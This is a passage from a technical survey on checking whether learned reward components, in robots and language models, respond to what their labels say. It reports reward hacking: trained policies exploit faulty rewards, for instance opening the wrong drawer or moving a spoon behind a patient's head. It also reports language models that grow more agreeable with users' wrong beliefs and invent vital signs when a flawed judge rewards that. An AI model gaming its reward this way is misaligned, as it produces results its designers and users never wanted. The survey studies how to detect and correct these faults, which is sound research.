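| Down | 0.280 (0) | −0.262 (0) | 0.018 (0) |
| Left, onto the monster | 0.287 (0) | −2.189 (−2) | −1.902 (−2) |
| Up | 0.312 (0) | −0.295 (0) | 0.017 (0) |

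Every sum is within 0.1 of the true value, but the "treasure" output is about 0.3 too high for every move, and the "monster" output is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. The separation penalties didn't prevent this shift from one output to the other. An edit test would largely miss the shift because it is nearly constant.

So training for separation doesn't seem able to replace testing. The masker takes the whole state as input. The weight it puts on the agent's coordinates could vary with the monster's position, and the "treasure" component would then receive information about the monster through the weights. This weakens the best argument for relying on training alone, which is that a component can't respond to an input it never receives, and that this would be a stronger guarantee than any finite number of edits.

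Orthogonality is also slightly the wrong goal, because both components need information about the agent's position. R-Mask's components are also named only after training, so training can't enforce the names.

Separation may still produce components that are more likely to pass a test, and the test would be easy to run on this grid. We could hold the agent and the treasure still, move the monster to each of the other 14 squares, and record whether the "treasure" output changes. Lu and colleagues compared the masks with the ideal ones but don't report moving the monster this way.

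### Searching for informative pairs of trajectories

Someone who edits states by hand has to guess what the fault might be. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead uses a program to search for revealing comparisons. The program produces pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state and then follow different actions, and reports the average reward of each. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

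The program scores each pair by a weighted sum of six criteria, which the researchers adapted from work on explanations in psychology and machine learning:

| Criterion | What the search prefers |
|---|---|
| Validity | a large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | trajectories with similar positions, actions and objects |
| Diversity | pairs that differ from earlier pairs in length, starting time and direction of the difference |
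| State importance | starting states in which the policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | alternatives with a high reward, which a trained policy would be more likely to produce |
| Sparsity | short trajectories |

Their main algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from each state of the original trajectory, it builds a tree of possible action sequences, completes them at random, scores the resulting pairs, and spends more time on branches that have scored well. It skips actions the policy would choose with a probability of 0.3% or less. A simpler algorithm departs from the original trajectory three times and then follows the trained policy.

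Wehner and colleagues tested both algorithms on a grid that represents a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They had inferred the reward from 1,000 expert trajectories. To evaluate the algorithms without human participants, they trained a second network on 800 pairs, described by 46 handcrafted features, to predict the learned reward for new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real outputs. The network learned most from the tree search's pairs, significantly less from the simpler algorithm's, and far less from random pairs. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5.5 for the simpler algorithm.

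Of the six criteria, validity was most strongly related to how much the network learned, and sparsity was almost unrelated. The sparsity result may not hold for people, who find it much harder than a network does to track many differences at once. The study covers only one learned reward in one environment.

Comparing two trajectories can suggest a fault without isolating it, because when the actions differ, the agent's position, its distance from the fire and the number of people rescued may differ too. Most pairs are therefore fat-hand interventions, meaning that they change several variables at once. However, the agent can reach every state in these trajectories, so the comparison avoids the objection that artificial edits are unrealistic.

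A small change could turn the search into a label test. For the delivery robot, we could search for pairs of short drives that contain no collisions under the written definition but differ as much as possible in the "collision" component. Any large difference would be a fault, and the search could find faults that nobody had thought to look for. Wehner and colleagues explained a reward that was not split into components, so they had no label to test.

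### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Recent experiments with robots use reward models that take camera images and a written instruction and score how well the robot did. The instruction is the score's implied label, so if the instruction is to open the middle drawer, the score should depend on the state of the middle drawer.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such a label by editing the simulator state. It studies Robometer, a model that outputs a probability of success from eight frames. The simulated robot arm sometimes opened the upper drawer by mistake. These runs scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as successful runs (0.64) and well above the average over all runs (0.32).

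The researchers then copied the simulator state, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, re-rendered the frames and scored them with the same model. They repeated this on a task where the arm had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a decoy.

| Task | Outcome of the run | Score on the original frames | Score with unnamed objects put back |
|---|---|---|---|
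| Drawer | wrong drawer | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Drawer | success | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Stacking | wrong cube | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Stacking | success | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A wrong-drawer run therefore lost about two thirds of its score when the edit undid the movement of objects that the instruction doesn't mention. However, if the gripper is still holding the upper drawer's handle, closing the drawer leaves the gripper pulling on nothing, and that odd image may lower the score too. The successful runs can't rule this out, because the unnamed objects had hardly moved in them.

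But a second edit supports the same conclusion. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle drawer than to runs that opened the upper one. It detects that a drawer has opened, but not whether the instruction named that drawer.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this fault. Robometer ranks a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall score is high because in at least three quarters of the failures the robot achieved very little, and those runs are easy to recognise. The red-wall detector looked accurate for much the same reason.

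The stacking task included an object swap. When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube the robot had picked up there. With a blue decoy, the score depended more on which cube the robot had picked up.

Luo and colleagues also address the question that Michaud and colleagues left open, which is when a flaw of this kind changes behaviour. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then produces a run $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, where $r(\tau)$ is the run's reward. If $p_\beta(c)$ is the probability of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, then for weak optimisation (large $\beta$)

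$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the runs it competes with. Wrong-drawer runs score 0.61 against an average of 0.32, so they should become more common. Putting the unnamed objects back lowers their score to 0.19, which is below the new average of 0.27, so they should no longer become more common.

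The training results matched these predictions. With Robometer as the reward, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. With the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. With the edited frames, the increases were 14.1 and 1.9 points. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything didn't remove the problem, so the improvement came from the reset. In 120 trials per condition on a physical arm, the robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.8% after training on the edited frames.

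The rule held in all nine studies where the researchers checked it, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. In the stacking task, the rule flagged one of three cube arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

The same comparison applies to the gridworld, where there were two permanent goals. Reaching a goal scored about 0 and everything else scored less, so the agent learned to reach goals. A goal-destroying object would score about 1, more than any other option. An edit test shows what a reward responds to, and comparing the edited scores with those of the agent's other options gives a reasonable first guess about whether that response matters.

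### Edited photographs and reworded instructions

In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) edited images instead of states, which let them include recordings of real robots. They used an image generator to change frames from successful runs while keeping the robot's pose fixed. Four kinds of edit turn success into failure: the robot handles the wrong object, the gripper closes on nothing, the gripper fails to let go, or another object replaces the target. Four other kinds should make no difference: they partly block the view, change the background, add or remove irrelevant objects, or recolour objects other than the target. Together, the eight kinds are close to a list of on-target and nuisance edits for a label such as "progress".

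The researchers trained a reward model on such edits and tested it on edited frames from other episodes. The main measure is how well the model's predicted progress along a run matches the true order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect score. An older model scored 0.951 on the failure edits and 0.939 on the nuisance edits. With the same kind of input, the new model scored 0.985 and 0.906, so it was better at recognising failures but worse at ignoring irrelevant changes. Its score on the nuisance edits rose to 0.958 when it also received context frames from the unedited version of the same run, but a robot at work would not have those frames.

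This measure can miss off-target sensitivity because the changes to backgrounds, irrelevant objects and colours last throughout a run. If recolouring a mug raised every progress value by the same amount, the order of the frames would stay the same and the score would not drop. Comparing the original and edited versions of the same frame would detect the shift. Xu and colleagues train on such pairs, with a target of zero change, but their benchmark scores measure order.

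Training on the edits helped robots learn. On three simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 72.2% to 80.6%, and to 86.8% when the model also saw earlier frames from the robot's own run. These figures come from one training run per condition.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests learned rewards on simulated scenes with new colours. Changing a cube's colour considerably lowered the accuracy of standard reward models, which had learned to rely on that colour. The paper proposes learning from people's preferences together with their stated reasons. On two pushing tasks with new background colours, this method still had accuracies of 0.793 and 0.900.

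Other work edits the instruction and keeps the video unchanged. *RoboReward* (2026) uses a language model to write new commands that a recorded video satisfies only partly or not at all, which gives graded examples of failure. Its scoring guide assigns the lowest score to a robot that handles a completely different object. But when Luo and colleagues tested the project's model, RoboReward-8B, on their drawer task, wrong-drawer runs and successes both averaged 0.95. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords an instruction without changing its meaning and checks whether the score for the same run changes. It excludes swaps such as "amber block" for "orange block" because they might refer to a different object.

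None of these robot experiments tests a named reward component, because each model outputs a single score for success, progress or preference. Luo and colleagues' design could do so with few changes. Suppose a drawer-opening reward had components called "gripper near the middle handle", "middle drawer open" and "other objects undisturbed". Putting the upper drawer back should change only "other objects undisturbed". The simulator already records the positions of the gripper and every drawer, so the reference components would take a few lines of code.

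## Whether labels hold on the states a trained policy reaches

Training a policy on a learned reward moves the robot towards states where the reward is high, including states where it is high by mistake. Those states may be rare or absent in the data used to check the labels. A component can therefore pass every edit test on recorded transitions but fail the same tests on states the policy reaches after a million training steps, even though the component hasn't changed.

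### How training magnifies a rare error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with a text generator that has three possible outputs.

| Output | Initial probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks good under the initial probabilities, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. Suppose that training multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation ($1/\beta$ in the drawer experiments). At $\lambda = 20$, output B has almost disappeared and average quality has risen from 0.74 to 0.86, so somebody who stopped there would conclude that the reward worked. At $\lambda = 200$, output C has 69% of the probability and average quality is down to 0.55.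 At $\lambda = 300$, C has 94% and average quality is 0.43.

The label is wrong whether the component's output is too high or too low, but an output that is too high is more likely to affect behaviour. A policy trained on the red-wall detector will keep away from red walls, so false alarms beside them will become rarer. Crashes into grey walls are not penalised, so they will become more common if they save time.

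A policy is also trained to maximize the sum of the components. A "progress" component could lead the delivery robot into an aisle where nobody has tested the "collision" component, even if "collision" gave it no reward for going there.

### High test accuracy and poor policies

The classic experiments on this problem date from 2022 and used small networks. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards on pairs of runs, each labelled with the better run. These rewards were undivided, so each network output one number with no named components. The training assumes that

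$$P(\tau_B \text{ is better than } \tau_A) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of run $\tau$. A program labelled the pairs using the true reward, so in the main experiment there was no human error. The runs came from an expert policy that took random actions some of the time, from never to always. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which make 52,326 pairs. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

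In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward | Learned reward earned by the first and second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
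| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the worse policy in all three tasks. The learning algorithm therefore succeeded in optimising the learned reward, which rules out failed optimisation as an explanation.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, higher speed came with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then reached speeds far outside the training data, where even a small weight produced a large reward. In Feeding, the spoon moved past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In Itch Scratching, the last section of the arm turned in circles near the target.

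We can't infer from these results how often learned rewards fail in this way, because the researchers chose tasks that showed the problem and averaged each figure over only three training runs. In Half Cheetah, a simulated robot has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. There, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the expert policy above the policy trained on that reward (816 against 191).

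Tien and colleagues also removed distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, these include the angles and angular speeds of the joints. The policy's performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. The same change didn't help in Feeding, because the main fault there involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on. Limiting a component's inputs can therefore prevent some off-target faults, but it can't ensure that the component uses the remaining inputs correctly.

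Another comparison explains why accuracy was a poor guide. The researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards, using a measure that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent for choosing a policy. On the training states, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that the policies visited during training, the larger network was further away (0.707 against 0.598). Anyone choosing between the two using the recorded data would have picked the larger network, which did worse later.

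By contrast, when the researchers hid some of the information that the Feeding reward depends on, the distance was about as large on the training states (0.684) as on the policy's states (0.699), so ordinary testing would have found that fault.

### A distance with the wrong sign

The true reward in Feeding includes the negative of the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all training runs, the spoon approached from the front, and the network learned to use the signed difference in position instead of the distance. We can turn this into a label test by imagining a separate component called "distance to mouth".

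Let $y$ be the spoon's position in centimetres on a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The intended component is $-|y|$ and the faulty one is $-y$. The edit moves the spoon 10 centimetres towards the back of the room.

| Spoon before and after | Intended output | Faulty output | Intended change | Faulty change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front, then 20 cm in front | −30, then −20 | −30, then −20 | +10 | +10 |
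| 20 cm in front, then 10 cm in front | −20, then −10 | −20, then −10 | +10 | +10 |
| 25 cm behind, then 35 cm behind | −25, then −35 | +25, then +35 | −10 | +10 |

The faulty component passes every edit test in front of the face, because the two formulas are identical there. It also passes every test that edits a nuisance factor, such as the spoon's colour, on either side of the head, because its output depends only on $y$. Behind the head, its response to the named factor has the right size but the wrong sign. Its raw outputs there are also positive, which a negated distance can never be.

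A trained policy helps show the tester what to test. The tester can place a spoon behind a head in a simulator without one, but has to think of doing so, and with dozens of inputs it is easy to miss the one that matters.

The spinning arm suggests that both the base state and the size of an edit matter. Suppose a component called "distance to target" also rises by 0.01 for each radian per second of joint speed. If speeds in the recorded data never exceed 5, an edit from 0 to 5 changes the output by 0.05, which passes a test with a tolerance of 0.1. An edit from 0 to 100 changes it by 1.0, which fails. Edits should therefore cover the range of values that the policy reaches.

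### What a small average error guarantees

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how much a learned reward can misjudge a policy. They wrote the theory for text models, but the argument is general. Let $L$ be the mean squared error of the reward on its training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, and let $D_\pi$ be the distribution that the policy produces. The average error under the policy satisfies

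$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{L}$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the two distributions differ. The first factor is a coverage coefficient, which grows when the policy often visits what the training data rarely contains.

Suppose a reward is wrong by 1 in a region that makes up 0.1% of the training data, and perfect everywhere else. Its mean squared error is then 0.001, which most people would accept. If the trained policy spends half its time in that region, the coverage coefficient is about 15.8 and the limit on the average error is 15.8 × √0.001 ≈ 0.50. The actual average error is also 0.5, so the limit is almost exact. If the region never occurs in the training data, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is nearly the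 case for the space behind the patient's head.

The harm to the policy is a separate quantity, the regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an upper limit for the case where training multiplies probabilities by $e^{\lambda r}$:

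$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\; C(\rho)\; \text{Var}_{\rho}(r^* - \hat r)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution from which we draw the examples to label, and regret includes the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model. $C(\rho)$ is large if $\rho$ seldom produces outputs that the optimised models produce often. A constant error doesn't affect the variance, which is reasonable because adding the same amount to every output's reward doesn't change which output is best.

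One response to this limit is to label examples that optimisation is likely to produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues draw them from the model optimised on the uncorrected reward, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. They tested this on a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has stated a wrong belief, with a judge that rewards agreement. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's score raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the initial model's answers left the error above 33%, because almost all of those answers were already right. With 256 labels drawn by the new method, the error fell to 2.1%.

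In another experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes, and the judge was corrected using only eight labelled notes. When those eight notes came from the initial model, the share of notes containing three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they were drawn by the new method, the share ended at 1.0%. Another language model supplied the labels in place of a physician, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

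Both theorems are about the whole reward. If "collision" is too high by some amount and "energy" is too low by the same amount, the total is correct and the regret is zero, but both labels are wrong. In Michaud and colleagues' two-goal gridworld, the policy was good even though the reward was wrong. We can apply the first limit to one component at a time, but we can't infer from good behaviour that the labels are faithful.

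### Robot rewards under optimisation in 2026

The drawer experiments are a more recent case, again with undivided rewards. Luo and colleagues evaluated policies after 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training, always on the same 512 starting conditions. In the series that began from a policy with some earlier reward-based training, Robometer already tended to score wrong-drawer runs above successes before this training began, ranking the success higher only 36.5% of the time. Over all 20,992 runs from the initial and later policies, the figure was 37.2%. Training therefore increased the frequency of a fault that was present from the start, rather than moving the robot into unfamiliar states where the reward broke down.

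The initial policy's own runs are enough to detect this kind of fault. Comparing the scores of wrong-object runs with those of competing runs takes 120 to 512 runs, while a single training run uses 5,040. Across the drawer experiments with Robometer that chose among fixed noise sequences, the score advantage of wrong-drawer runs had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in those failures, compared with 0.10 for the initial accuracy at telling successes from wrong-drawer runs.

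Such a check wouldn't have helped with the spoon if the initial policy never moved it behind the head, because a state has to occur before anyone can score it. To find faults like this, we need the states that later policies reach.

### Repeating the edits at successive checkpoints

The protocol below repeats the edit test at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training). No published study appears to have done this on named reward components, so the details are a proposal.

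1. Train a policy on the reward under test and save about ten checkpoints. Use several random seeds, because different training runs may find different faults.
2. Run each checkpoint and sample base states from its episodes. Include some rare states as well as typical ones.
3. Apply the same edits to these states, widening the range where the policy has gone beyond the recorded values. Compute the response matrix and its error against the reference components.
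4. Plot the on-target and off-target errors by checkpoint, with intervals from resampling whole episodes.
5. Add the failed cases to the component's training data, with outputs from the reference component, and retrain it. If the component is hand-written, correct the code.
6. Train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat the test with new base states.

Suppose we run this on the faulty "distance to mouth" component, with the edit that moves the spoon 10 centimetres back. The error is 0 for each state in front of the face and 20 centimetres for each state behind the head. With invented figures for where the spoon goes, the curve might look like this:

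| Steps of policy training | Share of base states behind the head | Mean on-target error | Mean off-target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 cm | 0 |
| 200,000 | 2% | 0.4 cm | 0 |
| 600,000 | 25% | 5 cm | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 12 cm | 0 |

A plot of off-target error alone would stay flat here. The table also shows why it helps to report errors separately for each group of states. The component was equally wrong behind the head at every checkpoint, and only the number of visits to those states changed.

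The scale $\sigma_i$ should stay fixed across checkpoints. Suppose the policy learns to avoid obstacles and collisions fall from 2% of transitions to 0.1%. Recomputing the scale would change the entry for the same drop of 1 from −7 to about −32, so an unchanged error would appear to grow.

Comparing each component with its reference on the unedited states takes almost no extra work and can reveal constant errors. The edits are still needed, because a trained policy can fall into a routine where the right and wrong rules give the same results, as they did in the warehouse recordings.

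### Whether retraining on the failures works

The protocol relies on new examples to repair the component. Tien and colleagues tried a similar approach, and it failed. In each round, they took 10 runs from the latest policy, paired them with each other and with the original runs, labelled the pairs, added them to the training data, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the policies were still poor.

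They also tried keeping the policy close to the training data. They trained a network to distinguish states in the training data from states the policy reached, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. Performance got worse because the policy learned to score well on the penalty too. The penalty network stayed fixed during policy training, so this doesn't rule out a version in which the network keeps learning.

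Edited pairs may work better than whole runs because a preference between two runs doesn't show which of their many differences made one better. If two transitions differ only in the spoon's position, and the reference gives the correct output for each, far fewer wrong rules fit the data.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) trained networks to output one named part of a reward, such as "avoid laptop". In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop. When the training examples moved the robot arm away from both objects, every model learned to avoid the area around both, not just the laptop. When the examples kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned something close to the correct rule. Its hand-designed inputs described each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Two other models, which had to learn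 these relations themselves, marked too large an area as costly, and an older model failed altogether.

The researchers created the edits themselves, used them for training, and trained each model from five random seeds. They didn't study a policy optimised on the result, so we still don't know whether the correction would hold after optimisation.

Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success in the drawer task using 384 labelled runs, 288 of them from policies at earlier stages of development, including some optimised on the learned reward. The classifier ranked a success above a wrong-drawer run 86% of the time, and training a policy on it increased successes without increasing wrong-drawer failures. However, they didn't compare it with a classifier trained only on data from the initial policy, so the runs from optimised policies may not be the reason it worked.

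### Cost and when to stop

The edits can take a lot of computation if the physics engine can't restore a saved state exactly, because we then have to replay the steps leading up to it. Suppose we test 100 base states from each of ten checkpoints with 12 edits, and replay an average of 150 steps to reach each state. Including the unedited versions, this takes 1,000 × 13 × 150 = 1.95 million simulator steps, about twice as many as Tien and colleagues used to train one policy. Exact restoring avoids most of these steps. Each new round also needs at least one new policy, and several if we want to compare seeds.

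Research on text models suggests that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the divergence between learned and true reward, but by less each time (survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also cites diminishing gains. It studies a different way to use a limited budget, inserting checks against a trusted reward during training and varying their frequency and targets.

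A sensible stopping rule is to set the largest tolerable error in advance and stop when the error on states reached by newly trained policies from several seeds stays within that limit for two rounds in a row. The policies must be new because a corrected component will usually do well on the states used to correct it. The result covers only policies trained about as long as the ones we tested, since a policy trained ten times longer may reach other states.

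If the error hasn't improved after a few rounds, changing the component is probably better than adding more data. In the Itch Scratching task, the learned reward didn't capture what counted as a scratch, even with more data and larger networks. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues gave the network an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. A designer with a written definition of the component can often add a similar input.

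If the reward is needed only for training in simulation, we can use the reference component itself instead of a learned one.

### Value components have no fixed reference

In the cases discussed so far, the correct output for a given transition stays the same throughout training. Value components are different because they forecast the future sum of a reward component under a particular policy. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that, for a given policy, the correct values don't depend on the component weights. But training with new weights produces a new policy, which changes the correct values.

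Suppose we put a person in the left corridor at the robot's fork. An early policy would hit the person 20% of the time, so the "collision" value of turning left should drop by about 0.2. A later policy steers around people and hits them 1% of the time, so the value should drop by about 0.01. If the network's value still drops by 0.2, its forecast is out of date, but the reward component may still be correctly labeled.

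Changing a nuisance factor such as colour can also change the correct value. Suppose the policy has learned to brake for red walls but not for grey ones. Repainting a red wall grey makes a crash more likely, so the "collision" value should fall, although the "collision" reward for any particular transition should stay the same. A test that requires the value to stay constant when the colour changes would therefore reject a correct forecast.

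To get a reference value, we fix the first action, let the current policy choose all later ones, and average the discounted rewards over many runs. We do this for the base state and the edited state, with shared random numbers where possible. If one run in twenty ends in a collision, it takes about 475 runs from each state to bring the standard error down to 0.01, whereas the reference for a reward component needs only one evaluation.

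These runs must follow the policy that acts on the total reward, whereas HRA assumes a policy that pursues a single component. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same rule in training. It learns a separate value function for each component but updates them using the policy based on their sum.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each value component into the expected reward at each future time step, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error. The first step's entry depends on the state, the action and the physics, but not on the policy's later choices. If that entry responds wrongly to an edit, retraining the policy can't be the cause. Errors that appear only in later entries may come from an outdated forecast.

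### Edits to states that nobody may ever reach

Sampling base states from a policy avoids unrealistic ones, but the edit can still produce a state that the policy would never reach. Some people would ignore label failures in such states because those failures will never affect the robot. Others would take them seriously because the states the current policy reaches are a poor guide to the states a stronger one will reach.

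Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, offer measures that make this disagreement more concrete. They wanted to explain a policy's choice by showing a different, easily reached state in which it would choose otherwise. A state with similar features can still be hard to reach. For example, the delivery robot may be a metre from a point on the other side of a shelf and still need 60 actions to drive there.

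For a state $x$ and a sequence of actions $A$ leading to the new state, their reachability measure is just the number of actions:

$$R(x, A) = \text{len}(A)$$

A second measure, fidelity, is 1 minus the probability that the policy would choose that sequence, so lower is better. If the policy would choose each of ten actions with a probability of 0.9, the sequence has a probability of about 0.35 and a fidelity score of about 0.65. A third measure covers chance events, which may change the outcome before the agent arrives. Gajcin and Dusparic search for good sequences by building a tree of possible actions from the current state.

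We could run the same kind of search from a base state to an edited state and report the results with each failure. Reachability is whether the robot could get to the edited state, while fidelity is how likely the current policy is to produce it. A spoon behind the patient's head would have had a poor fidelity score under the expert policy, but the arm was able to move there, and it did after training on the learned reward. Discarding edits that the current policy rarely produces would have removed this test, which was the one that mattered.

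The case for ignoring an edit is much stronger when no sequence of actions can produce the edited state, as when the edit removes the gridworld's permanent goals. But failing to find such a sequence in a few hundred attempts doesn't prove that none exists, particularly for a robot with continuous movements.

It seems best to keep all the failures and rank them. Wrongly high outputs in states that the current policy visits come first, followed by those in states that a short sequence of actions can reach. Failures in physically impossible states, such as those where the robot is driving through a solid wall, come last. The search should also allow for changes that the robot doesn't make itself. For example, a warehouse manager could paint a red wall grey, even though the delivery robot has no action that does this.

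## Tests of labelled outputs in concept bottleneck and text reward models

Some image classifiers produce intermediate outputs with names such as "red fruit" or "yellow tail", and some models that grade text produce separate scores for "honesty" and "verbosity". Researchers have tested whether these names are faithful more often than they have tested the names of reward components in control tasks.

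Some of these lessons should also apply to a robot's learned components. Overwriting an output doesn't test whether its label is accurate, a network can predict a labelled property accurately from the wrong evidence, and training on more combinations of properties makes the labels more reliable. Other results are specific to images or text. Blacking out part of an image can only test a component that reads images. A program can easily check whether a contact force exceeds 5 newtons, but text attributes such as "helpful" have no definition that it could check.

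### Overwriting an output and editing the input

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input $x$ in two steps. Detectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$ estimate the probability that each named concept is present, and a front-end model $h$ computes the answer from those estimates alone:

$$\hat{y} = h\big(g_1(x), \dots, g_m(x)\big)$$

For a photograph of a mole, the concepts might be dots and streaks, and the answer might be the probability of melanoma. A reward made of learned components has the same structure, except that addition replaces $h$.

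Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, distinguish two ways a person can intervene. In confirmation, the person corrects a detector's output. If the detector reports dots on unmarked skin, a doctor can set "dots" to 0 and let $h$ recompute the answer. In manipulation, the person edits the input. If the detector misses some faint dots, the doctor can enhance them in the image so that the detector picks them up.

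Confirmation can't show whether an output's label is faithful, because it never runs the detector on a new input. It only shows how much the answer depends on that output, as forcing "collision" to 0 does in the robot's route planner. Manipulation does run the detector on a changed input, as repainting the wall does. But it only counts as a test if we fix the edit in advance, because the detector can't fail if the doctor keeps enhancing the dots until it responds.

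### Invented robots and Sudoku boards

Ordinary photographs are hard to manipulate because datasets rarely record everything in the picture. Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate images of fictional robots for a model to sort into "Glorps" and "Drents". Each robot has nine body parts, each with two basic variants. Feet also come in ten subtypes and hands in six, so there are 10 × 6 × 2⁷ = 7,680 robots, each drawn in one of 71 colour schemes. The generator specifies every part of every robot and the rule that links parts to types, so it could easily redraw a robot with one part changed.

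The main experiments use confirmation instead, so they don't test the labels directly, but some of the results are still relevant. The detector for "has knees" did no better than chance because knees are hard to make out in the images. The two identical-looking cartons pose the same problem.

Average accuracy did not show how much the knee concept mattered. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that was right about 80% of the time overall but no better than chance on knees. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved 11%. Swapping their answers about knees also swapped the gains. Testers of reward components should report accuracy for each label separately, because an average can be high even when one of eight labels is useless.

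Correcting every output to its true value lowered the accuracy of one version, the label-free concept bottleneck model, from 71.9% to 53.6%. This version learned its concepts from an image model's labels instead of human ones. To find out why accuracy fell, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the outputs with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. This changed no yes-or-no answer, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The front-end model had been using information in the exact probabilities, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, that had little to do with whether the concept was present, a problem known as leakage. A "collision" component could leak in the same way if it varied between −0.8 and −1 with wall colour during real crashes. An edit test would detect this only if it compared exact outputs, not just whether they passed a threshold.

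The task in the second benchmark is to decide whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Making the images blurrier lowered each detector's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. Small error rates also add up in a reward chart, even though it has fewer labels. If each of eight bars is wrong 3% of the time and the errors are independent, about 22% of charts contain at least one wrong bar.

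### Detectors that look in the wrong place

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out the part of an image that a concept refers to, such as a bird's tail, and measured how far the concept's output moved on a scale from 0 to 1. They then blacked out a part that belongs to a different concept. If a detector relies on the right part of the image, its output should change after the first edit but not the second.

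| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | trained without human concept labels | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Triangles and squares | standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
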